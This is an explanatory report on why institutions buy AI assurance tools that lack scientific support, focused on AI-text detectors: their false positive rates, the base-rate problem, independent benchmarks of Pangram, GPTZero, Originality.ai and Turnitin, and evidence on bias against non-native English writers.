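# Why institutions buy AI assurance tools that lack scientific support

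## What is an AI assurance tool, and what would count as scientific support for it?

An AI assurance tool is a product or service that uses or inspects artificial intelligence, and that an organisation buys to show or check that something is safe, genuine or compliant. The British government's *Introduction to AI Assurance* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2024) defines assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, a product or an organisation. It distinguishes trust from "justified trust", which rests on reliable evidence.

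Schools, universities, public bodies and companies buy such tools. One familiar kind is the AI-text detector, software that estimates whether a person or a language model (a program such as ChatGPT) wrote a text. A teacher pastes in an essay and gets back a score, often with a line-by-line breakdown. The first detector appeared in January 2023 and dozens have followed, according to CELT, the University of Kentucky's teaching centre. Another kind is the weapons scanner at a school entrance, which uses software to assess from sensor readings whether someone is carrying a gun or a knife. Other tools check AI systems themselves. In a bias audit, for example, an outside firm examines the inputs and outputs of a system that ranks job applicants to see whether it treats any group unfairly.

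The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the British market for checking AI systems, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024. It also acknowledged that the quality of what they sell is "currently unclear". A tool that nobody has tested may still work well. If it then fails a fair test, we know that it doesn't work under the conditions of that test.

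### Detection, decisions and harm

The most modest claim a seller can make is that the tool detects something, such as AI-written prose, a knife or a biased hiring model. A stronger claim is that people who use the tool make better decisions. A still stronger one is that the tool reduces harm, so that fewer students cheat or fewer people get hurt. Sellers mostly publish figures about detection, though buyers mainly want the reduction in harm.

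Medical researchers have long distinguished between these claims. Radiologists use a six-level scale, adapted from Fryback and Thornbury (1991), that starts with technical performance and accuracy, continues with changes in diagnosis and treatment, and ends with patients' health and the cost to society. *Beyond Accuracy*, a paper on tests for infectious disease, restates the principle that each level is necessary and none is sufficient alone. *Systematic review of the effects of care*, which covers rules that help doctors diagnose, cites an analysis of a large sample of randomised trials of diagnostic tests, in which a test's effect on doctors' decisions did not correlate with its effect on patients. Accuracy was also a poor guide to usefulness.

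Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, applied the scale to 173 AI products certified for sale in Europe. By March 2023, 66% of the products had at least one peer-reviewed paper about them, but only 31% had any evidence above the level of accuracy. Of the papers added since an earlier review in 2020, 45% were independent of the vendor. European law requires clinical evidence before such a product goes on sale, but that evidence is not public. So a hospital cannot tell from the literature whether the remaining third of products work well, though the lack of papers is not evidence that they work badly.

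Going from a text detector's result to a decision about a student takes three inferences. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) sets them out: the essay resembles machine prose, so a machine probably produced it, so this student used AI, so this student broke the rules. Each inference needs its own evidence. For example, the student may have used a grammar tool that the course allows, and the finished prose can't show whether that happened.

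### From an advertised figure to a measured outcome

The weakest evidence is a number in an advertisement. GPTZero's *Product Comparison*, a page by one of the main detector companies, advertises that its software catches more than 99% of text from several current models and wrongly flags fewer than 0.03% of human texts. A buyer who has only those figures cannot judge whether they apply to the essays that need checking. *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, by the rival company Pangram, criticizes a competitor's "naked number in isolation" for this reason. It also reports that GPTZero wrongly flagged 2.01% of human documents, in a set Pangram chose, when GPTZero was advertising a rate of 1%.

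A seller's test is better when its data are published, because an outsider can then repeat it. GPTZero provides some of the information needed to do this. It names three collections of learners' essays that it used and states that it counted only texts of at least 300 words. However, the company still decided what to test and what to publish.

An independent test is one that people whom the seller neither pays nor controls design, run and publish. Its value depends on validation, meaning a check against known answers under conditions like those in which the buyer will use the tool. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, show how a buyer's own archive can supply the answers. They studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, half of the admissions cycles dating from before ChatGPT could have had any real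 effect. Any flag on those older essays was almost certainly wrong. GPTZero, at its strictest setting, wrongly flagged 0.8% of the older applicants, and Pangram 0.3%. (GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its software, which is a favour and hardly amounts to control.)

Even a good independent test becomes outdated. The University of Kentucky CELT warns that detectors' performance shifts as companies release and adjust language models, often in less than a semester.

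In a field trial, researchers compare the decisions that a tool's intended users make with and without it. In radiology, that means doctors read scans with the software on and off. A university could give misconduct panels cases whose true history the researchers know, and show the detector's score to only half the panels.

The strongest evidence is a measured change in outcomes. Antonissen and colleagues cite MASAI and PRAIM, two trials of AI in breast-cancer screening, as high-level real-world evidence, and note that little such evidence exists outside breast imaging.

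This ranking is rough because it mixes who ran a test with what it measured. A buyer could learn more from a seller's large trial on real decisions than from an independent professor's check on fifty essays.

### What a flag is worth

The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless or human-made items that a tool wrongly flags. The *false negative rate* is the share of items it should flag but misses, so a detector that catches 90% of AI-written essays has a false negative rate of 10%. The *base rate* is the share of all checked items that the tool should flag. These three rates determine the *positive predictive value*, the probability that a flagged item really is AI-written or a weapon. A seller can measure the two error rates in a laboratory, but the base rate depends on where the buyer uses the tool.

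An AI detector might catch 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly flag 1% of human ones. Turnitin, the plagiarism-checking company, reported about that false positive rate when it launched its detector, according to *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, published by the British higher-education think tank HEPI. If AI wrote 20% of 10,000 essays, such a detector would flag 1,800 of the 2,000 AI-written essays and 80 of the 8,000 human ones, so a flag would be right about 96% of the time. If AI wrote only 1%, the detector would flag 90 of the 100 AI-written essays and 99 of the 9,900 human ones, and a flag would be right about 48% of the time.

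| Share of essays AI wrote | Correct flags | Wrong flags | AI essays missed | Chance that a flag is right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 10 | 48% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 100 | 91% | 98.1% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 80 | 200 | 96% | 97.2% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 50 | 500 | 99% | 94.5% |

If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of AI text the tool catches and *f* the false positive rate, the positive predictive value is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*). When *b* is small, this value depends heavily on *f*. In Schnell's example, a tool with 95% detection and 5% false positives is right in only 16% of its flags when the base rate is 1%. With GPTZero's advertised figures, the same formula gives about 97%. The base-rate problem is therefore severe for a mediocre detector but mild for an excellent one, provided the advertised rate holds up on the buyer's own essays. The problem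 is worse for weapons scanners because weapons are far rarer than AI-written essays.

In *Heads we win, tails you lose*, Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) make this calculation central to their case against AI detectors in education. Using the same 1% false positive rate and 90% detection rate, they calculate that a flag is right 47.6%, 90.9% or 97.5% of the time when AI wrote 10, 100 or 300 of every 1,000 papers. University misconduct panels commonly decide on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), so the same flag could meet or miss that standard depending on how many papers AI wrote. A school does not know that number, because students who break the rules do not disclose it and counting AI-written papers with a detector assumes the detector is accurate. Bassett and colleagues conclude that, in practice, nobody can ever know the probability that a flagged paper is AI-generated.

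A school that knows a tool's false positive rate and the share of essays it flags can work out the largest share of flags that could be wrong. The number of wrong flags cannot exceed the false positive rate multiplied by the number of essays checked. If the rate is 1%, at most one flag in twenty is wrong when the tool flags 20% of essays, but as many as half could be wrong when it flags only 2%. In the admissions study, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants in 2025, compared with almost none before ChatGPT. If the 0.8% error rate from the older applications still held, no more than about one in seventy of the flagged applicants was innocent.

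Bassett and colleagues object that students who read AI prose every day may come to write like it, which would make error rates measured on old essays too low for new ones. Essays written under supervision could settle this, though few schools will have many of them. The average error rate for a whole programme also doesn't transfer to a single class or student.

### When a test finds no errors

Epoch AI, a research group, ran Pangram on 495 human texts, and it flagged none as AI-written. Its false positive rate may still be above zero, but is probably below about 0.6%. This limit comes from a shortcut called the rule of three, by which an event that doesn't occur in *n* trials probably has a true rate below 3/*n*.

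Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, taking it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a rate close to 3/*n* for more than about thirty trials. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a clean run would be below 5%. In the paper's example, published series of keyhole operations had recorded no major blood vessel injury that cost a life or a limb, but the series were so small that they were compatible with risks from 0.4% up to 12%.

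*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists also apply the rule to subgroups, where smaller samples give wider limits. Epoch AI's sample included 165 pieces of fiction, so the limit for fiction alone is 1.8%. To support a claim that a tool wrongly flags under 0.03% of human texts, testers would need to run it on about 10,000 of them without one wrong flag.

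For a school with few AI-written essays, the difference between a false positive rate of zero and one of 0.6% is large. In the example with a base rate of 1%, the higher rate means roughly 60 wrong flags beside 90 right ones, so a flag is right 60% of the time instead of always. The rule also assumes that the texts in the test resemble the texts the buyer will check, so a test on blog posts without a false positive, however large, doesn't put an upper limit on the error rate for fifteen-year-olds' homework.

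### Why "99% accurate" is not enough

Overall accuracy is the share of all items that a tool classifies correctly. In the table, it falls as the share of correct flags rises. The detector is most accurate, at 98.9%, in the row where more than half its flags are wrong. A program that never flagged anything would score 99% on the same items. The detector is least accurate in the bottom row, where 99% of its flags are right.

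A single figure also doesn't show what cut-off was used to label text as AI-written. A looser cut-off catches more AI text but also flags more people who didn't use AI. When Isley and colleagues counted GPTZero's "mixed" and lower-confidence labels as AI use, the false positive rate per essay rose about tenfold. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026) notes that Turnitin no longer displays a number for results below 20% because false positives are more common in that range.

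Misses are also easy to leave out. The Authors Guild, an American writers' association, tried several detectors on human writing, and The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* cautions that the tools that did best could still miss plenty of AI text. Isley and colleagues could not measure misses because they had no applications that they knew to be AI-written. Bassett and colleagues imagine a detector that flags 23 of 50 reports with no false positives but passes 11 others that AI also wrote. It misses about a third of the AI-written reports, and the students it catches are the ones who are worst at hiding their use of AI.

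Whether the rate of wrong flags is per essay or per student also matters. At 1% per essay, a student who writes and submits 40 essays over a degree has about a one-in-three chance of being wrongly flagged at least once, if errors fall at random. Errors probably cluster on certain students instead, so fewer students would be wrongly flagged, but some would be flagged repeatedly.

The percentage on the teacher's screen is a different measure. "98% AI-generated" may be a rescaled model score, or the share of sentences that look machine-made, as Schnell points out. If it is meant as a probability, it depends on the base rate of AI-written texts in the collection the seller used to calibrate it. If half of those texts were AI-written, a score of 98% corresponds to a probability of about 33% in a class where AI wrote one essay in a hundred.

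## How accurate are AI-text detectors?

In independent tests, the best commercial detectors wrongly flag well under 1% of human texts, while an old open-source one flags most of them. Detectors vary far more in how much AI text they miss. The same product can catch nearly all the text from one language model and miss four-fifths of the text from another.

### Scoring how predictable the words are

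A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. One kind of detector runs such a model over a finished essay and records the probability of each word the writer used. Language models mostly generate probable words, so their prose tends to be more predictable than a person's.

The usual measure is *perplexity*. If a text has *N* words, and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gives word *i* in light of the words before it, then

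perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) )

Suppose a language model assigns three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their perplexity is 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely choices. If the third word had been an odder one, with a probability of 1/1,000, the perplexity would be 20. The detector flags a text whose perplexity falls below a cut-off.

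The simplest detector in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses nearly the same calculation as perplexity. It averages the logarithms of the probabilities under a small open model but skips the exponential. More elaborate detectors also measure how much perplexity varies across the text, which detector makers call burstiness. The idea is that people mix plain sentences with surprising ones, while machines write more evenly.

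A program that measures only how predictable a text's words are can't tell machine prose from contract clauses, laboratory methods or essays by people with a small English vocabulary, because those are predictable too.

### Learning from labelled examples

The other kind of detector is a classifier, a program trained on texts already known to be human or AI-written. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) built one for each of 23 versions of language models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. They had each version rewrite 3,164 abstracts of scientific papers published before ChatGPT, then trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to give the rewrites high scores and the originals low ones. They set each detector's cut-off so that it flagged 1% of other human abstracts. The detectors typically caught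 99.9% of new rewrites by the version they were trained on.

Commercial classifiers use far more data and some extra steps. Pangram looks for human texts that its detector mistakes for AI, generates AI texts that closely match them, and retrains the detector on both. Turnitin says it did not program its classifier to measure perplexity or burstiness. Epoch AI describes GPTZero as relying on those two measures, while the peer-review paper describes it as a neural network trained on human and AI text.

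*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) warns that classifiers with high benchmark scores may have learned the quirks of their training examples instead of anything general about machine prose. Nakajima and Mizuno examined one version of this problem by training detectors only on a company's earlier models and then testing them on the next one. For 18 of 20 new versions, the detectors still caught at least 85% of rewrites. But they caught only 27% from GPT-5 and 4% from Muse-Glimmer, a model that Meta released in 2026. These two models' vocabulary had changed the most from their predecessors'. A detector can therefore work for several releases and then fail on the next.

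### The 2025 benchmark

Early results were poor. Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 detectors in 2023 and found them "neither accurate nor reliable", and in 2024 Perkins and colleagues measured an average accuracy of about 40% on AI-written text. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) still quotes the 2023 finding as an objection to detectors in general. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, call the 2023 study out of date because the tools it tested relied on older techniques.

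Jabarian and Imas, economists at the University of Chicago, collected 1,992 human passages written before 2020. About half were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés and reviews. They had four language models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each write a set of passages on the same topics at similar lengths. Jabarian and Imas then ran all the passages through three commercial detectors and an open-source one, a version of RoBERTa that OpenAI had trained to recognise text from GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They declare no financial interest in the results.

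In the table, the first figure in each cell is the detector's false positive rate. The second is its highest false negative rate across the four language models.

| Kind of text (average words) | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (80) | 0.5% / 0.5% | 1.7% / 1.6% | 2.4% / 5.0% | 31% / 51% |
| Restaurant reviews (133) | 0.8% / 2.0% | 2.2% / 4.5% | 1.0% / 7.0% | 52% / 33% |
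| Blog posts (199) | 0% / 1.0% | 0% / 2.1% | 0.5% / 4.5% | 65% / 29% |
| News articles (460) | 0.1% / 0.3% | 0.3% / 1.0% | 1.0% / 1.7% | 78% / 14% |
| Résumés (790) | 0% / 0% | 0.1% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 69% / 13% |
| Novels (967) | 0% / 0% | 0.3% / 0.6% | 0.5% / 3.2% | 53% / 22% |

Pangram equalled or beat the others in every row. All three commercial tools did worst on reviews, the shortest texts. RoBERTa flagged 78% of the human news articles as AI-generated, and it did worse than chance at telling the two apart, giving human articles higher scores than AI ones more often than not. Someone who has tried only a free detector this old could reasonably conclude that detection doesn't work.

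These figures somewhat overstate every tool's accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best cut-off for each detector and each kind of text using their knowledge of which passages were AI-written, which no buyer can do. With the cut-off set at the midpoint of the scale for every detector and kind of text, Pangram still flagged no human passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%. But at that cut-off Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4, compared with 4% or less in any genre at the cut-offs the researchers had chosen for it.

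For a school, the larger gap is in the material. There is not one student essay among the 1,992 human texts.

### Setting a limit on false accusations

A score of 0.7 from one detector may mean something quite different from 0.7 from another, so using the same cut-off for both doesn't compare them fairly. Jabarian and Imas propose that a buyer start from a *policy cap*, the highest false positive rate it is willing to accept.

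A university might decide to tolerate wrong flags on no more than 0.5% of human essays. It runs each detector on essays it knows to be human and finds the lowest cut-off that keeps the false positive rate within that limit. It then applies that cut-off to texts it knows to be AI-written and measures the share the detector misses, which is its false negative rate. The detector with the lowest false negative rate performs best at that limit, even if the products score text on different scales.

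When the university allows at most 0.5% of human passages to be flagged, Pangram missed between 0.1% and 0.4% of AI passages, depending on which model had written them, and Originality.ai missed between 1% and 23%. GPTZero missed all of them because its scores cluster at the extremes. Any cut-off between 0.1 and 0.9 flagged the same 0.7% of human passages, so GPTZero could stay under the cap only by flagging nothing. If the university doubles the cap to 1%, GPTZero misses at most 3% of AI passages and beats Originality.ai on three of the four models.

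The sample size limits how small a cap can be tested. A cap of 0.5% corresponds to about ten of the 1,992 passages, which is enough for a test. Jabarian and Imas also report results for a cap of 0.01%, but that is a fifth of one passage, so a sample of this size can't test it. To apply a cap, a buyer also needs a product that gives a numerical score and lets them choose the cut-off.

Jabarian and Imas also calculated that Pangram cost about 2.3 cents for each AI passage it correctly flagged, compared with 4.2 cents for Originality.ai and 5.7 cents for GPTZero. On this evidence, a buyer would not have had to pay more for accuracy.

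### Newer models and imitated styles

Epoch AI ran its own test in June 2026, using newer language models. Its human texts were the 495 passages mentioned earlier, each about 500 words long and written before ChatGPT by one of 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Epoch AI had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write 297 passages from a short, plain prompt and another 297 in imitation of a particular author.

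GPTZero, like Pangram, flagged none of the human passages. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction, a false positive rate of about 10% for that genre. Jabarian and Imas had measured a rate of 0.3% for the same company's product on novels. The two tests used different product versions and different fiction, and either could explain the gap. A buyer who relied on the earlier figure for short stories would have underestimated the false positive rate by a factor of more than thirty.

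| AI text missed, out of 297 | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Imitating an author | 30 (10%) | 32 (11%) | 53 (18%) |

Most of the misses were in scientific writing. Each tool missed 24% to 29% of the imitated science but only 1% to 5% of the imitated fiction. Pangram did worst on Gemini's scientific passages, missing 16 of 33.

Epoch AI lists several limitations of its test. The smallest groups contain only 33 passages. It counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss, and counting it as a catch would lower Pangram's miss rate on imitations from 10% to 6%. It tried only one form of imitation, one length of text, and each product's default setting. It also took five passages from each author, so one author whose writing is easy to misclassify could have produced several errors. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.6% for Pangram's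 false positive rate if the 495 passages are treated as independent. If errors cluster entirely by author, the proper count is 99 authors, and the upper bound rises to about 3%.

Nakajima and Mizuno tested the same version of Pangram, 3.3.2, on a larger human sample. It flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts (0.02%), with a statistical upper limit of 0.11%. They also tested it on 400 abstracts rewritten by each of 23 model versions. It missed 6.5% of those by GPT-5 and 80% of those by Muse-Glimmer, even though they counted a miss only when Pangram called the text fully human. The miss rate varied by subject, from 27% in the social sciences to 45% in the health sciences, and didn't simply increase with newer models.

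These miss rates are much higher than those Epoch AI found for plain prompts, probably because the task was different. Each model summarized a real abstract as main points and then wrote a new abstract from them, so the content was human and the text was short. Scientific prose was also the hardest kind in Epoch AI's test. For abstracts, a flag from this version of Pangram was strong evidence that a machine had written the prose, but the lack of one was only weak evidence of human writing.

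NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened one track of its 2026 submissions with Pangram and, based on its flags, rejected 178 papers (18% of the track) without review. Nakajima and Mizuno did not test whole papers, but if the error rate for abstracts also applies to them, at most about one of the rejected papers was written without AI help.

### Turnitin's figures

Jabarian and Imas, Epoch AI, and Nakajima and Mizuno all left out Turnitin, whose detector is among the most widely used in education. The company says its false positive rate is under 1% for documents it scores as more than 20% AI-written. Before each update, it runs the detector on 700,000 academic papers from before ChatGPT. That is a far larger sample than any independent researcher has used, but Turnitin runs the test itself. At a 1% rate, the test would produce 7,000 false positives, so the company must know its error rate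 much more precisely than "under 1%".

Turnitin's false positive rate is higher for single sentences than for whole documents. *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection*, by Turnitin's chief product officer, Chechitelli, distinguishes the two rates, and the company has put the sentence rate at about 4%. If that is the share of human-written sentences that the detector wrongly marks as AI-written, a human-written essay of 50 sentences would contain two marked sentences on average. A teacher would normally not see those marks, because Turnitin doesn't display scores below 20%. The company introduced this rule soon after launch, in response to customers' complaints about false positives. At the same time, it raised the minimum length from 150 words to 300.

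Turnitin also acknowledges that it misses some AI-written text in exchange for fewer false positives. For example, it says that a document it scores as 50% AI-written could contain as much as 65% AI writing.

There are few independent tests. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* reported that Turnitin declined to make its service available for testing. The most recent independent test is a small one by Lucky Atamhenwan, an academic at Central Queensland University who also founded an AI company. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026), Atamhenwan submitted 81 essays to Turnitin, some written by people, some by chatbots and some by a mix of both, and it flagged none of the fully human ones.

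This result is consistent with the company's claim but doesn't confirm it. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 300 human essays with no wrong flags to show that the true rate of wrong flags is probably below 1%, and Atamhenwan had fewer than 81. Turnitin then changed the design of its English-language detector in October 2026, four months after the report, so the version that universities now use is largely untested by outsiders.

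### Mixed and short texts

Nearly all the figures so far are for texts written entirely by a person or entirely by a machine. Students often mix the two, for example by drafting an essay and asking a chatbot to improve it, or by writing half and generating the rest.

On Atamhenwan's essays, which mixed human and AI text, Turnitin's score was often too high when AI had written 15% to 40% of the words and consistently too low when AI had written 70% or more. Turnitin replied that its scores still rose with the share of AI text, and that artificial mixtures may not resemble real submissions. Both points are fair, but a university that punishes students according to the percentage would still get many cases wrong.

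For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite 642 published abstracts from four fields to improve the prose. Pangram, which provided access to its software, flagged 64% of the rewrites of abstracts from 2013–2015 and 80% of the rewrites of recent ones. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. Neither tool flagged any of the 306 original abstracts from 2013–2015. When Gemini wrote new abstracts from the articles themselves, Pangram missed fewer than 3% of them and GPTZero missed about 15%.

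Karr and colleagues conclude that detectors punish acceptable editing. Their numbers also support a kinder reading, which is that Pangram did what its makers built it to do and recognised prose that a machine had reworded. Whether those flags are errors depends on what the student's university allows. A university that bans all AI rewording would count them as catches, and one that permits it would count most of them as false accusations. (The test doesn't cover mere correction of grammar, since the instructions asked for rewriting.)

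Pangram flagged 27% of the recent theology abstracts in their original form, compared with 2% in chemistry. It flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts. This suggests that some theologians now use AI, though a change in how people write could also explain the increase.

Disguising AI text also makes detectors miss more of it. Karr and colleagues found that disguise defeated Pangram almost completely, but Jabarian and Imas found that it made little difference.

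Short texts give a detector less evidence. Jabarian and Imas tested passages of under 50 words separately, and false positive rates rose as high as 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero. GPTZero missed 44% of the very short news items by Claude Opus 4 and Pangram missed 22%, though these percentages seem to be based on only nine items. Originality.ai returned no score for some passages. Turnitin's minimum of 300 words avoids the worst of this problem. But the company warns that in a document of a few hundred words, its detector mostly flags either all of the text or none of it, so it may mark a partly human text as entirely AI-written.

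### Updates and real classrooms

Epoch AI notes that detector companies may update their products without notice. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on September 30, 2026. As a result, the two most informative tests of Pangram's accuracy in 2026 cover a product that is no longer sold, though its replacement may well be better.

Still, updating a detector involves compromises. Nakajima and Mizuno tried two ways of covering all 23 model versions at once. Running 23 specialised detectors together caught almost everything, but wrongly flagged 12% of human abstracts because each detector added its own false positives. A single detector trained on all 23 versions kept false positives near 1%, but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Recalibrating the 23 detectors to act as one brought false positives back down, but they still missed one in six of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Dropping old models from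 the training data is also risky, because detectors trained on any one of OpenAI's three latest models in the study caught almost none of GPT-4's rewrites.

Turnitin publishes a list of the language models it can detect. In the version that mentions the October 2026 update, the newest entries date from March 2026, and neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.8 appears. The detector may still catch their text, since most new models in Nakajima and Mizuno's experiments resembled older ones closely enough to be detected. But a university can't assume that the last published accuracy figure applies to the chatbot its students are using this term.

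Detectors also disagree more often on real writing than on benchmark texts. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero both classified 200 human and 200 AI texts without an error. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), which Pangram staff co-wrote, compared the two tools on 1,000 published news articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI-written. The tools disagreed on 118 articles, and in 108 of those Pangram labelled the article AI-written and GPTZero labelled it human-written. At least one tool was wrong in each disagreement, but the articles' true origin is unknown, so the comparison can't show which.

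The admissions essays that Isley and colleagues studied are the closest of these texts to what a university checks, because they came from real applicants. The study also tested how well staff can identify AI writing without a detector. Five admissions officers read up to 100 essays each and rated how likely it was that AI had written them. The researchers had no record of who had written the essays, so they used GPTZero's labels as the answers. Given one essay labelled AI and one labelled human, the officers would have rated the AI-labelled essay as more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One officer gave almost every essay the same rating. Where an officer's rating differed from GPTZero's label, the officer may sometimes have been right.

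## Do detectors wrongly flag non-native writers?

Some detectors wrongly flag non-native writers. In early 2023, several flagged most of the essays by non-native writers that researchers tested. Among newer tools, the gap between how often non-native and native writers are wrongly flagged ranges from large to too small to measure. For the commercial detectors that universities buy, nearly all the direct tests on non-native writers' essays come from the companies that sell them.

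### The 2023 experiment

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) first raised the concern in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They took 91 practice essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, from a Chinese education forum, and compared them with 88 essays by American eighth-graders, aged about 13. The TOEFL essays dated from 2020 or earlier, so no chatbot could have written them. In March 2023 they ran both sets through seven detectors: GPTZero, Originality.ai, ZeroGPT, Sapling, Crossplag, a tool from the education site Quill, and OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones.

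Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 (98%) were flagged by at least one of the seven detectors. That is not the error rate of any single detector, because each essay had seven chances to be flagged. All seven flagged 18 of the essays, whereas they would have agreed on about three if their errors had been independent. The detectors therefore shared many errors, and a teacher would have gained little by checking one detector's flag with another.

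The proposed explanation is that learners tend to have a smaller vocabulary and use simpler sentences, so a language model can predict their next word more easily, a property called low perplexity. James Zou, one of the researchers, told Education Week (2023) that English learners in American schools may use more common words while they expand their vocabulary. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the rest. Liang and colleagues also examined 1,574 papers accepted by ICLR, an AI conference whose deadline fell before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts from countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity, even among papers with similar review scores.

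To test whether word choice affected flagging, the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The average share flagged fell from 61% to 12%. They then asked it to simplify the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, and the share rose from 5% to 57%.

This experiment's results are more convincing for the TOEFL essays than for the American ones. ChatGPT had reworded the American essays, so the detectors may have been partly right to flag them. That objection doesn't apply to the TOEFL essays, which the detectors were less likely to flag after a machine had rewritten them. An honest learner could have avoided suspicion by having AI rewrite their essay, which is what the detectors were supposed to catch.

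### Objections and the sellers' replies

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small and that most of the seven detectors relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019. A more serious problem is that the two groups differed in age, purpose and preparation as well as language. A 13-year-old is completing a school assignment, while an exam candidate is practicing for a test and may have memorized a standard essay structure. The study also didn't test Turnitin, which many universities already had, so it provides no evidence about that detector.

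Turnitin ran its own comparison later in 2023. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, the company reported a statistically significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than 300 words. Turnitin's detector doesn't score texts that short, so by this account the bias doesn't affect the scores customers see. But the comparison may have missed a difference in longer texts, and how large a difference it could miss depends on the sample size.

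GPTZero, one of the original seven detectors, has since retested its software on learners' essays and advertises a low error rate, but the test excluded texts under 300 words, and so left out short exam answers. Pangram reports that its detector flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays, and it has also published results on larger collections of learners' writing.

These are all sellers' own tests. The 91 essays have been public since 2023, so any company can check its detector against them, or adjust the detector until it passes. Even if Pangram made no such adjustment, zero errors in 91 essays puts the upper limit on its false positive rate at about 3.3%, by the rule of three. That rules out a rate near the 61% reported in 2023, but not 30 wrong flags in every 1,000 learners' essays, which would be a serious bias if the rate for native speakers were one in 1,000. The larger collections can narrow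 that range, provided the company did not use them for training.

Independent results for the same brands have improved too. GPTZero and Originality.ai both had low false positive rates in Jabarian and Imas's 2025 test. Results have probably improved for learners as well, but the test didn't measure this because it included no student essays.

### Larger tests on student essays

Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) at Pindrop, a voice-security company, used a much larger sample in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*. They tested 16 publicly available detectors on 41,743 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12, including 10,664 by English learners. Schools had recorded each writer's sex, ethnicity and economic status, so the researchers could examine those as well.

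Twelve of the 16 detectors gave learners' essays higher (more machine-like) average scores, but Stowe and colleagues describe the effect as "typically small". In four detectors, it was both statistically significant and an important influence on errors. The table shows some of the results. Its middle column gives the chance that a detector ranks a random AI essay above a random human one; guessing would give 50%. The last column gives the learners' average score minus everyone else's, in points out of 100.

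| Detector | Ranks AI above human | Gap against learners |
|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 99% | 0.1 |
| Glimpse | 95% | 4.7 |
| Binoculars | 91% | 1.0 |
| RADAR | 71% | −0.6 |
| Ghostbuster | 67% | 14.3 |
| DeTeCtive (MAGE version) | 48% | 18.0 |
| ZipPy | 26% | 13.5 |

The three detectors with large gaps are poor detectors overall, and two of them do worse than guessing. Across all 16, the errors of more accurate detectors tended to depend less on who wrote the essay and on its length and perplexity (a correlation of −0.49). A buyer who chooses an accurate detector will therefore probably get a fairer one, though a correlation of that size leaves room for exceptions.

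Stowe and colleagues held perplexity and length constant when they tested whether the effect was significant. If Liang is right that detectors flag learners because their prose is predictable, this understates the bias, because comparing only equally predictable essays removes the difference that causes it. The table shows the gaps without this adjustment, and most of them are still small.

The researchers also found that seven detectors were significantly more likely to flag essays by non-White learners than other essays, while only one was more likely to flag essays by White learners. Sample size may explain part of this contrast, because the same gap is easier to detect in a larger group, and there were 9,443 essays by non-White learners and 1,221 by White learners.

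Most detectors were less likely to flag essays by Black students. Yet *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* cites a 2023 survey in which Black teenagers in the United States were twice as likely as White or Latino teenagers to report being falsely accused of using AI. Unfair accusations can evidently come from teachers' suspicions, or from how teachers act on a flag, even when the software is less likely to flag a group's essays.

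*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) found a more consistent gap. All four open detectors it tested were more likely to flag school essays by English learners than those by other pupils. The benchmark pairs 208,166 human texts with AI versions and includes about 4,000 essays from each group. Basu, Zhang and Raheja work at Superhuman, which makes the writing assistant Grammarly.

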